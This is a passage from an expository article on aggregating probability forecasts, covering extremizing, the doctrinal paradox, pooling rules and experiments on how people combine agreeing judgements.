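For two experts, no rule can improve on 0.706 without the prior or on 0.760 with it. The listener needs the prior to know which way to move the average. The recommended factor multiplies the distance between the average and the prior, measured in the forecast's units, not in log-odds. The factor depends on the number of experts and approaches 1.73 as that number grows.

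These figures are for the worst case. With two observers of the hidden coin, plain averaging achieves 77% of the possible improvement. But the guarantees fall quickly as experts are added, because the right factor can vary more. For ten experts, it is 1 if their evidence is identical and 10 if their evidence is entirely separate. Neyman and Roughgarden show that when the listener doesn't know which of these is true, no fixed factor can guarantee more than 33% of the improvement.

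### The Good Judgment tournament

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament with 100 to 150 questions a year about world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, and much of the evidence for extremizing comes from its data.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compares ways of combining forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 questions. The mean log-odds, multiplied by a single fitted factor, had the lowest squared error. Even without the factor, the mean log-odds did better than the mean or the median of the probabilities.

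Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested their own rule on forecasts from 44 "superforecasters", whom the project had selected for their first-year results. The group made an average of 24 forecasts per event for 123 events, 23 of which happened.

| Rule | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always report the base rate | 0.152 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.132 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.128 |
| Partial-information rule | 0.123 |

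The partial-information rule was better calibrated than the averages and better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. It also needed no past questions to set its factor. But the differences are small for a sample of 123 events, and only 19% of those events happened, while the model assumes a prior of 50%. Moving an average from 40% to 30% therefore counts as extremizing in the model, even though it moves the average towards the base rate. Some of the gain may come from this shift towards the base rate rather than from pooling separate evidence.

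Teams of superforecasters needed little or no extremizing, and forecasters who rated their own expertise highly needed less than others did. The paper's explanation is that such people already know most of what their colleagues know. Alternatively, people who feel expert may state probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which then need less correction.

### Football forecasts

In *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Reeves and Pennock reach a different conclusion about which average to use. They studied 2,231 players in an online contest who gave probabilities for American football games in 2004 and earned points based on their squared errors.

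Averaging helped most players, since only 16% beat the average group of five, 5% beat the average group of ten, and six players beat the whole crowd. For groups of every size, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities did better than the geometric mean of the probabilities and every power mean of the odds, including their geometric mean. Averaging the odds worked better only for a group made up entirely of the best players, and a listener would have to identify those players in advance.

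### Metaculus

On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the order is reversed. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared rules on 899 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known. The table gives squared errors, with and without extra weight for recent forecasts. Sevilla chose the extremizing factors, between 1.5 and 1.6, to fit the same questions.

| Rule | Equal weights | Equal weights, extremized | Recent forecasts weighted more | Recent forecasts weighted more, extremized |
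|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.112 |
| Median | 0.134 | not tested | 0.121 | not tested |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.116 | 0.111 |

The mean log-odds did best in every column, and the median beat the mean of the probabilities. Giving more weight to recent forecasts made a bigger difference than the choice of average, improving each rule by 0.013 to 0.016, about twice the gap between the two kinds of mean.

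Sevilla also tried applying Neyman and Roughgarden's factor to log-odds, which avoids having to fit a factor to the data. With a prior of 50%, the squared error was 0.111, as good as with the fitted factor. With a prior of 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", the error fell to 0.106, the lowest of all. Sevilla acknowledges that nobody could have known that share exactly beforehand, though it seems to have been fairly stable over time.

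Neyman had reservations about this use of the theorem, which concerns estimates of quantities, not log-odds, and advised setting the factor from data. The right prior is also hard to find. In a reply to Sevilla, Mennen suggests using the closing forecast from an earlier round of the same question. Mennen also suggests asking well-calibrated people who know little about the subject and haven't researched it.

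### Why the records disagree

Much of the disagreement over which mean to use is about how far the combined forecast should be from 50%. The mean log-odds is usually further from 50% than the mean of the probabilities, so it has an advantage when a crowd's average is too close to 50% and a disadvantage when that average is too extreme. In Sevilla's data, the mean log-odds led by 0.006 to 0.008 before extremizing, but by only 0.001 once each mean had its own extremizing factor.

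The football players seem to have made bold forecasts. Their average score was well below zero. If zero was the score for always saying 50%, as is common in such contests, players would on average have done better by always saying 50%. But 64% of them scored above the average, so a minority with very low scores must have pulled it down. Such people distort the mean log-odds more than the mean of the probabilities.

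By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident from then until late 2021. An extremizing factor fitted to the whole history would therefore be too large for the later questions. When the factor was fitted to only the previous 100 questions, the extremized forecast was barely better than the alternatives over roughly the latest 200.

A factor can also be too large for one score but harmless for another. On 847 Metaculus questions, multiplying the mean log-odds by 2.5 barely changed the squared error, from 0.116 to 0.115. But it worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, from 0.370 to 0.386 (lower is better).

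Shared evidence could also explain part of the disagreement. Football fans mostly see the same results, injury news and betting odds, so their agreement may justify little extra confidence, while people who forecast a foreign election may have read quite different things. We can't use the records to separate this explanation from the one about boldness, because shared evidence and exaggeration both lower the best factor. For two sources, a fitted factor of 1.5 could mean that they are calibrated and share some evidence, like Ann and Ben, or that their evidence is entirely separate and each overstates its log-odds by a third.

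### What a fair test would hold fixed

A comparison of averages should give each rule the same forecasts, made at the same time, and the same prior. Each average should have its own factor, fitted on earlier questions and scored on later ones. The comparison also needs one policy for reports of 0% and 100%, because their log-odds are infinite. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar replaced them with 0.1% and 99.9%, but the choice of replacement values can change the result. If 23 forecasters say 50% and one says 100%, replacing the 100% with 99.9% gives a mean log-odds forecast of 57%, while replacing it with 99.9999% gives 64%. The mean of the probabilities is 52% either way.

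Even a fair contest of this kind would show only which rule suits a particular crowd. An experimenter would have to control the overlap to find out whether it explains the result. For example, pairs of people could judge a settled fact with an even prior, such as the colour of a hidden ball. In half the pairs, both people would see the same evidence, and in the other half, each would see separate evidence of the same strength. The experimenter should first check that the individuals are calibrated, so that exaggeration isn't mistaken for overlap.

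The pairs in which both people report 0.7 are the informative ones. The answer they favour should be right in about 63 of 90 such pairs with shared evidence, and in about 76 of 90 with separate evidence. If both groups were right equally often, the experimenter would have reason to doubt that the people were using their evidence as all of these models assume.

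## Third disputed question: one question or several linked ones?

Even a listener who knows exactly how reliable the sources are and how much evidence they share can have trouble combining their answers to several linked questions. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it.

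| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other, as they did for the three observers who voted on two coins. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The defendant is not liable if the court votes on the conclusion, but is liable if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them.

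Voting on premises can even lead to a decision that everyone opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise passes by two votes to one, but all three oppose giving up the pay rise.

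### Why replacing the majority rule doesn't help

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. They consider groups of two or more people who judge at least the statements P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q". The group's judgements must meet the same three standards as each member's:

- Completeness: for every statement, the group accepts either it or its negation.
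- Consistency: the group never accepts both.
- Deductive closure: the group accepts every statement on the list that follows from others it accepts.

They then place three conditions on the rule:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements that meet these standards.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: whether the group accepts a statement depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every statement.

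The theorem is that no rule can satisfy all these conditions. In the example of the three judges, "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "these aren't both true" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that statements with equal support get the same treatment, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, which implies that there was a contract, a statement it did not accept.

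The proof extends to larger odd groups by adding judges in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. In an even group, "P and Q" and its negation can have equal support, so the group would have to accept both or neither.

Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, and a court that votes only on premises gives it up. But people may disagree about which statements are the premises. An employee may be more confident that the pay rise should stay than about any of the three reasons, and so conclude that the majority must be wrong about one of them.

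A group can also give up one of the other requirements. Majority voting is consistent if an odd number of people can line up so that, on every statement, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgements match that person's. Alternatively, the group can let one member decide, which violates anonymity.

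Requiring a large enough majority also avoids contradictions. With k questions, more than (k−1)/k of the votes for each accepted answer is enough. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted answer, so at least one member accepts them all. That member's answers are consistent, so the accepted answers are too. In the contract case, k is 3 and an answer needs more than two thirds of the votes, so all three judges would have to agree. They disagree on every question, so the court would reach no verdict.

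### Which vote is more likely to be right

Suppose each judge has a competence of 0.7 on each premise and all errors are independent. The table gives the probability that the court reaches the right conclusion.

| | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| One premise true | 0.831 | 0.886 |
| Both premises false | 0.953 | 0.977 |

A majority of the three judges is right about a given premise with probability 0.784. If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right verdict only when both majorities are right, which has probability 0.784² = 0.615. In a vote on the conclusion, a judge votes "liable" only if they accept both premises. Each judge does so with probability 0.49, and at least two do so with probability 0.485. If both premises are false, both methods are usually right, but voting on the conclusion is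 wrong less often because a judge rarely accepts both false premises.

With three judges, the two methods disagree only when the votes split as in the contract case. If the premises are independent and each has an even prior, the margin rule gives each a probability of 0.7 after a two-to-one vote. The probability that both are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. So "contract", "breach" and "not liable" are each more likely true than false, even though they can't all be true. The probabilities are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the court turns each into a yes or no.

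Because 0.49 is close to one half, the two methods are almost equally accurate overall in this case, at 80.7% for voting on premises and 80.9% for voting on the conclusion.

Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the methods more generally in *Democracy and Argument*, using the example of a university department that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. Voting on the premises is usually more accurate, but voting on the conclusion tends to do better when there are few voters, their competence is low and candidates seldom meet either standard, because voters can correctly reject a candidate for the wrong reasons. If a candidate is a good researcher but a poor teacher, a voter who believes the opposite on both counts will still vote against tenure.

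But the advantage of voting on the conclusion may only reflect a tendency to reject candidates. If candidates meet each standard 30% of the time, three voters who judge each standard correctly 70% of the time are right 87.1% of the time when they vote on the premises and 89.5% when they vote on the conclusion. Rejecting every candidate without a vote would be right 91% of the time.

If the group also needs the right reasons, voting on premises is always at least as good. Whenever most voters are right about both premises, a majority is right about each premise, but the reverse doesn't hold. In the three-voter example, the group gets both premises right with probability 0.615, while most voters are right about both with probability 0.485. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that citizens can challenge a decision more easily when the group has voted on the reasons for it.

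The gap can be very large in big groups. Suppose 101 judges each have a 60% chance of judging each premise correctly, and both premises are true. Voting on the premises gives the right conclusion about 96% of the time. Voting on the conclusion does so less than 1% of the time, because each judge has only a 36% chance of accepting both premises.

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, look separately at how often a group accepts a true conclusion and how often it accepts a false one. They also propose an intermediate rule, which accepts the conclusion if more people accept both premises than reject the first, and more accept both than reject the second. The table gives their results for 11 judges. In the table, "false" means that exactly one premise is true, which is the case where the group is most likely to accept a false conclusion.

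| Rule | Accepts if true, competence 0.6 | Accepts if false, competence 0.6 | Accepts if true, competence 0.75 | Accepts if false, competence 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on premises | 57% | 19% | 93% | 3% |
| Intermediate rule | 26% | 5% | 78% | 1% |
| Vote on conclusion | 17% | 3% | 66% | 1% |

If the two error rates matter equally, voting on the premises is the best of the three rules for any odd group of three or more and any competence above one half. The ranking can change if wrongly accepting is worse than wrongly rejecting. For example, if wrongly accepting is ten times as bad, 11 judges should vote on the conclusion if their competence is 0.6, use the intermediate rule if it is 0.75, and vote on the premises if it is 0.9.

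This is compatible with Bovens and Rabinowicz's finding that voting on the conclusion is sometimes more accurate. In the cases they identify, the conclusion is usually false, so there are more opportunities to accept it wrongly. That has the same effect as counting each wrong acceptance more heavily.

Both comparisons assume that a judge's errors on the two premises are independent, which doesn't fit the contract case very well. As Alabert and Farré point out, a judge who finds that there was no contract can't find that the defendant breached it.

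### Averages that link unrelated questions

Using probabilities avoids the contradiction between verdicts, but combining them can change how the questions are related. In the example of the two unflipped coins, one person gave each coin a 1/3 chance of heads and the other gave each a 2/3 chance. Both thought the flips were independent, but the flips are correlated in the average of their opinions.

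Carl Wagner, who has defended averaging, responded to a similar example by arguing that the listener should first average the chances for each coin and then assume the coins are independent. Each coin then has a 1/2 chance of heads, and each of the four sequences has a probability of 1/4. Easwaran and colleagues agree that this calculation is sometimes right, but object that the averaging rule doesn't specify when to use this calculation. Wagner later showed how to preserve independence between any questions chosen in advance, but Easwaran and colleagues consider this method ad hoc.

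Multiplication gives the same answer without this extra step. For each of the four sequences, the product of the two people's probabilities is 4/81, so rescaling gives 1/4 each. Easwaran and colleagues prove that if two sources both treat two questions as independent, multiplying their probabilities for every pair of answers keeps the questions independent.

The guarantee can fail when the listener adds a third question that depends on the other two. Suppose two people think that two coins are fair and independent, and that a bell rings 90% of the time if the coins match and 50% of the time if they don't. If the listener multiplies their probabilities for every combination of coins and bell, the chance that the coins match rises from 50% to 62%, so the coins become correlated even though both people agreed that they were independent.

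Not every case of independence is worth preserving, however. Wagner points out that on a fair die, rolling an even number is independent of rolling a multiple of three. Someone who thinks the die is loaded may also consider these independent, but only by numerical coincidence. The correlation that averaging creates between the two coins is correct if the listener can't tell which person has the chances right.

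### A company that is certain to lose money

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, show how a group that averages its members' probabilities can accept bets that are certain to lose money. Half of a company's board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance. The other half reverses these figures. Everyone thinks the success of one factory is independent of the success of the other.

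A broker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of this at 5/9, so the average is also 5/9, and the board accepts, expecting to gain about $560. The anvil factory then fails, and the broker offers another bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The average probability of this is 1/2, so the board expects to gain $500 and accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whatever happens to the balloon factory. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker could have guaranteed the board a loss with a similar bet on the success of the balloon factory.

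The board loses because it goes back to equal weights after learning about the anvils. The members who expected the anvil factory to fail thought this twice as likely as the others did, so they should now have twice the weight. The balloon factory's chance of success is then 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, and the board should refuse the second bet. Averaging therefore works here if the board updates the weights as well as the opinions.

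Geometric pooling avoids the loss in a different way. It gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2. The board therefore refuses the first bet, even though every member puts that chance at 5/9.

### When the answer depends on how the question is divided

Averaging log-odds separately for each question can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen.

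| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Average | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Average of log-odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The odds that the experts give to A are 1, 1/3 and 1/3. Their geometric mean is 0.48, which corresponds to a probability of 32.5%. B and C get the same probability, so the total is only 97.5%. For the question "A or B?", the method gives 67.5%, although the separate probabilities of A and B add up to 65%.

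One reply to the post suggests rescaling the three figures so that they add up to 100%. Mennen objects that A's probability would then depend on whether anyone had asked about B and C. With geometric pooling over all the outcomes, listing B and C separately can raise A's probability but never lower it. If a listener knows this, the lower figure can't have been right to start with.

The rise can be justified, though, if the sources have separate evidence against the alternatives. In the two-toss example, each source ruled out the other's alternative to "heads, tails", so geometric pooling raised the probability of that sequence from 1/3 to certainty. Asking only whether the sequence was "heads, tails" would be a mistake in that case, because both sources would answer 1/3 and the listener would not learn what they had ruled out.

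Multiplying probabilities can go wrong in the same way. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a listener who doesn't know Bob's birthday and gives each day a probability of 1/365. Alice says it is either 8 or 9 April, with a probability of 0.5 for each. If the listener asks only whether it is 8 April, Alice's report has odds of 1, so multiplication leaves the probability at 1/365. If the listener multiplies the probabilities for all 365 days, the probability of 8 April rises to 1/2. Dividing out a shared prior of 1/365 would also correct the yes-or-no calculation.

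Sevilla describes the general problem in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*. Suppose a listener merges outcomes B and C into "not A". New evidence then multiplies the odds of A by

e_A ÷ [(b × e_B + c × e_C) / (b + c)],

where e_A, e_B and e_C are the probabilities of the evidence given each outcome, and b and c are the listener's priors for B and C. The strength of the evidence for A therefore depends on how likely the listener considered B compared with C.

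A commenter on the post suggested a simple example of this, a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Three people all start with a probability of 1/2 that the coin is fair, and all see it land heads once.

| Prior: fair | Prior: two-headed | Prior: two-tailed | Fair, after one toss of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

So there is no single answer to how strongly a toss of heads supports "fair" over "not fair". Another commenter gives an everyday example. Two people doubt that a pupil will go to Harvard, one because it is so hard to get in and the other because the pupil likes science and will probably prefer a technical university. If the pupil wins a maths contest, the first person may become more confident that the pupil will go and the second less confident.

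Sevilla recommends great care when merging outcomes. In the post's application, a network of linked probabilities, merging them after all the updates gave better results. Merging earlier is harmless if the evidence is equally likely under each of the merged outcomes, because their relative priors then make no difference.

### Which properties a rule can keep

The table compares the rules when sources give probabilities for several outcomes. The last two columns assume that the listener combines the full list of outcomes and then rescales.

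| Property | Averaging | Averaging log-odds, one question at a time | Geometric pooling | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An outcome's probability doesn't depend on how the listener divides up the others | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| If all sources give the same probability, it stays the same | Yes | Yes | No | No |
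| Two questions that all sources treat as independent stay independent, if the listener combines only those two | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ruling out an outcome before or after combining gives the same result | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No rule can have all of these properties while treating everyone equally. Russell and colleagues show this with an example in which one person gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and another gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. If the rule keeps any probability on which they agree, C stays at 2/7. Their probabilities for A and B are swapped, so a rule that treats both people alike and all outcomes alike must give A and B 5/14 each.

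Suppose everyone learns that A is false. Updating the combined probabilities gives B 5/9 and C 4/9. If each person updates first, one gives B 2/3 and C 1/3, while the other gives B 1/3 and C 2/3. Combining these updated opinions must give 1/2 to each, so the result depends on whether the group learns that A is false before or after it combines its opinions.

If the order must not matter, the group has to let some unanimous probabilities change. This can make sense because people can agree on a number for opposite reasons, as the company's board did when every member gave a 5/9 chance that exactly one factory would succeed. Russell and colleagues also prove that geometric pooling with equal weights is the only rule that makes this order irrelevant, treats all people alike and all outcomes alike, changes gradually as the members' probabilities change, and keeps the group's view unchanged when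 its members agree about everything. Multiplication meets all of these conditions except the last, which it has to fail in order to add up separate evidence.

The group must also let an outcome's probability depend on what people think about the other outcomes, because a rule that looks at each statement separately can make the order irrelevant only by always following the same person. Easwaran and colleagues argue that such a rule would be a mistake in any case. Suppose two friends watch a race between three horses, and each gives Horse A a 1/3 chance of having won. If they also give the other two horses 1/3 each, neither friend has learned anything, and Horse A should stay at 1/3. If instead both have independent evidence that Horse B won, and give it nearly 2/3 and Horse C almost nothing, their combined evidence should make them more confident in Horse B. Horse C's probability is already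 close to zero, so Horse A's must fall, and multiplication lowers it to about 0.2.

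## How people combine agreeing judgements

When two advisers give the same probability, most people adopt it. When the advisers say "likely" instead of giving a number, people more often reach a stronger judgement than either adviser. Whether either habit is a mistake depends on what the advisers know, which participants in many experiments have to guess.

### Words and numbers

*Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies with 7,334 participants. In a typical study, two financial analysts predict whether a share price will be higher in a year. Some participants read that both analysts put the chance at 60–69%, while others read that both call a rise "rather likely". Participants then give their own forecast on a ten-point scale, where either description corresponds to a 7.

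According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Gaertig works, more than 29% of the people in one study who read "rather likely" chose 8, 9 or 10, compared with slightly more than 10% of those who read numbers. Most people in both groups didn't go beyond the analysts, although the paper's subtitle is "likely and likely is very likely".

The difference between words and numbers also appeared when participants read the forecasts one at a time, heard from more than two advisers, predicted real baseball games, or bet money on a football game. It appeared for low forecasts too, where two forecasts of "rather unlikely" often led people to an even lower estimate.

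Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations, but none received strong support. People might assume that advisers who use words have different information, or they might treat words as opinions and numbers as facts. Numbers might also be harder to evaluate, so in one study participants learned that a forecast above 50% was a good sign. Dinerstein reports in *How to Combine Experts' Predictions?* that telling participants the information came from a different source made no difference.

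These results don't show that people are wrong to average numbers. If both analysts say 65%, the right answer may well be 65%, either because they read the same company reports or because an ordinary share has about that chance of rising in a year.

The gap between the formats is harder to defend. An analyst doesn't gain evidence by saying "rather likely" instead of "60–69%". Unless people have some reason to think that advisers who use words know different things, they are either too bold when combining words or too cautious when combining numbers. The studies can't show which, because they don't specify the advisers' evidence.

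### The direction of a phrase

Besides expressing different probabilities, "rather likely" draws attention to the chance that something will happen, and "rather unlikely" to the chance that it won't. To separate this difference in focus from the difference in probability, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, added a positive phrase for a fairly low probability ("a chance") and a negative phrase for a higher one ("not completely certain"). They asked 597 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, the chance that a share price would rise, after hearing one analyst and again after hearing a second who said the same thing.

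| Both analysts say | Probability people think it means | Rating after one | Rating after both | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A chance" | 42% | 5.91 | 6.77 | +0.86 |
| "Rather likely" | 68% | 7.03 | 8.04 | +1.01 |
| "Rather unlikely" | 27% | 4.15 | 3.49 | −0.66 |
| "Not completely certain" | 52% | 5.49 | 4.97 | −0.52 |
| 30–40% | not asked | 4.77 | 5.32 | +0.55 |
| 60–70% | not asked | 6.71 | 7.21 | +0.50 |

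The positive phrases raised the rating and the negative ones lowered it, whatever probability they conveyed. The evidence from "a chance" is a little weaker than it looks, because the average rating after hearing it once was already above the middle of the scale. But even people who first rated it at 5 or below never lowered their rating after hearing it again.

Numerical forecasts also raised people's estimates, unlike in Mislavsky and Gaertig's studies. The increase is odd for forecasts of 30–40%, because a second independent report of 35% should raise the probability only if the prior was below 35%.

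Listeners may be able to infer where a speaker started from the direction of a phrase. Teigen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to call a 30% chance of rain "unlikely" if it had fallen from 50%, and preferred a positive phrase such as "a small chance" if it had risen from 10%. A listener who has to divide out the prior needs to know that starting point. Two people who say "a chance" and mean 42% haven't said that a rise is probable, so participants who respond to the direction of the phrase seem to be making an error. Their response would be more sensible than it looks if they were using the direction to infer the prior, but nobody has shown that they reason this way.

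In another study, 920 people judged pairs of unequal forecasts on a scale from 0% to 100%. Those who heard only one analyst per company took "a chance" to mean 41% and "rather likely" to mean 60%, an average of about 50%. Those who heard both phrases about the same company said 54%. For "rather unlikely" and "not completely certain", the single judgements averaged 40%, but the combined judgement was 33%. The direction of the phrases therefore moved the average answer, but it stayed between the two forecasts.

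The order of unequal forecasts mattered much more. When the same people rated one forecast and then both, those who read 30–40% followed by 60–70% ended at 6.13 out of 10, and those who read the same figures in the opposite order ended at 4.70. Neither averaging the two figures nor adding up their evidence can justify that gap. Participants may have read the change as a trend, or let the second analyst settle the disagreement, although they were told to use both forecasts.

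### When people know what each adviser saw

Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, told participants what evidence each adviser had. In their scenario, a company picks employees at random to form tennis doubles teams, and two scouts forecast whether a team will beat a random team from another company. In some matches both scouts have watched both players, so they share their evidence. In others each scout has watched a different player, and because the players were paired at random, one player's skill gives no information about the other's.

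Each participant judged matches of both kinds, with scouts who used either words or numbers throughout. Participants rated the team's chances on a nine-point scale after the first scout's forecast and again after the second's. In one study of 241 people, both scouts gave the same forecast, such as 70%. In the other, of 238 people, the forecasts differed by one step, such as 70% and 80%. The table shows how far the average rating moved towards the nearer end of the scale.

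| | Separate evidence | Same evidence | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical forecasts | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Slightly different forecasts | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

Independence affected people's adjustments only slightly, accounting for about 3% of the variation in each study once the other factors were set aside. The choice between words and numbers accounted for 5% in the first study and 3% in the second. When both scouts thought the team would probably lose, the average adjustments for separate and shared evidence didn't differ significantly in either study.

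Strueder and Windschitl found that people responded to independence about equally whether the judgements were in words or numbers. They had expected independence to matter more for words, because they thought two numbers trigger a habit of averaging.

This task comes closer to having a right answer than the share price forecasts. Nothing favours either company, so the prior is about 50%. Suppose the result depends on the sum of the players' skills plus some luck, as in the bell-curve model of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar. Two separate reports of 70% then justify a probability of at least 85%. If the nine points on the scale stand for equal steps from 0% to 100%, people should have moved by at least 1.2 points, about three times as far as they did. The comparison is rough because the scale had labels only at its ends ("terrible chance" and "excellent chance").

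People aren't clearly wrong to adjust their judgement slightly when agreeing sources share the same evidence. Two scouts who watch the same players can still misjudge them independently, so a second opinion has some value.

In earlier experiments that Strueder and Windschitl review, people mostly ignored how far advisers' information overlapped. Strueder and Windschitl think their own participants noticed because the random pairing made independence obvious and the task had little else to distract them. The effect might disappear with more advisers or in a less familiar setting.

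### Two weak tests for a rare trait

Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, pose a question that requires much less guessing. One newborn in 100 has a genetic trait. The trait is present in 70% of newborns who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. The tests are conditionally independent. How likely is a newborn who tests positive on both to have the trait?

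The answer is 98.3%. The prior odds are 1 to 99. A positive result on test A raises them to 7 to 3, so it multiplies them by 231. A positive result on test B raises them from 1 to 99 to 1 to 4, so it multiplies them by 24.75. Together,

1/99 × 231 × 24.75 = 57.75, and 57.75/58.75 = 0.983.

Counting newborns makes this less surprising. Among a million, 10,000 have the trait. Suppose test A finds 7,000 of them and wrongly flags 3,000 others, while test B finds 5,000 and wrongly flags 20,000 others. Both tests will flag about 3,500 newborns with the trait. But false alarms are rare among the 990,000 without it, so independent tests will both wrongly flag only about 61. (The number of true cases that each test finds is made up, but any other number gives the same final probability.)

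Piccione and Rubinstein asked students in New York and at the University of East Anglia versions of this question. They explained independence in everyday language and described the trait's frequency as "a very small proportion" instead of 1%. In another version, the frequency was 20%. Between 91 and 94 students answered each version in the table.

| Answer | Rare trait, tests at 70% and 20% | Rare trait, tests at 80% and 60% | 20% have the trait, tests at 70% and 20% |
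|---|---|---|---|
| The two figures multiplied | 14% | 21% | 10% |
| Their average | 20% | 27% | 9% |
| The higher figure | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| Anything above the higher figure | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Correct | 3% | 1% | 17% |

Averaging is a mistake here because the question rules out the assumptions that could justify it. An answer of 45% means that the positive result on test B lowered the probability from 70%, even though that result alone makes the trait about 20 times as likely as before. Perhaps people see 20% as evidence against the trait because they compare it with 50%, or with the 70% from the other test, instead of with the prior.

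In the last column, a positive result on test B leaves the probability at its starting value of 20%, so it adds no information and the right answer is 70%. The 17% of people who gave that answer may not have worked this out, since 14% also answered 70% when the trait was rare and that answer was wrong.

The students earned nothing extra for accuracy, and Piccione and Rubinstein don't claim that these percentages apply to people in general. They also cite an experiment by Budescu and Yu in which people came closer to Bayes' rule than to averaging when the signals were extreme and agreed closely. In the rare-trait question, 70% and 20% don't look like agreement, though both are strong evidence for the trait.

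### If everyone averages

Piccione and Rubinstein then use two simple models to ask what would happen if everyone combined evidence in these ways. They offer the models as exercises and don't claim they are realistic.

One model of how opinions spread can be illustrated with a hidden fair coin. Newcomers keep joining a crowd. Each gets a glimpse of the coin that is right 60% of the time, asks one member of the crowd how likely heads is, and combines the answer with the glimpse. If the crowd already knows how the coin landed and newcomers use Bayes' rule, each newcomer learns the truth from the person they ask.

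If newcomers average, that knowledge doesn't last. In the only stable pattern, everyone's credence in heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the coin landed heads, the 40% of the crowd whose own glimpse was wrong think tails is more likely, because averaging that glimpse with one other opinion from that range can't bring them above 0.5.

The other model is a jury that convicts only if everyone votes guilty. The smallest example has two jurors, a 10% prior probability of guilt, and private evidence for each juror that points to the correct verdict 90% of the time. The jurors want to convict only if the probability of guilt is at least about 89%. A juror's vote makes a difference only if the other votes guilty, so a careful juror treats that guilty vote as a second piece of evidence. One piece of evidence for guilt raises the probability to 50%, and two raise it to 90%. Jurors who use Bayes' rule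 can therefore vote as their own evidence suggests, and they convict 81% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones.

Jurors who average 50% and 50% stay at 50%, so they never have enough reason to vote guilty, and every guilty defendant goes free. This result depends on jurors thinking about when their vote matters, which Piccione and Rubinstein accept is unrealistic. They also note that their survey asked about two similar tests, and that people may combine their own evidence with another juror's vote differently.

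In much larger juries whose members may have very strong evidence, jurors who use Bayes' rule almost never make a mistake, while jurors who average almost never convict anyone. Convictions also disappear if only a fixed share of the jurors average, because the verdict has to be unanimous. Jurors who adopt the higher of the two probabilities convict nearly all guilty defendants, but also some innocent ones, about 1.4% with the prior and threshold from the two-juror example. By the jurors' own standards, the harm from those wrongful convictions cancels the whole benefit of convicting the guilty.
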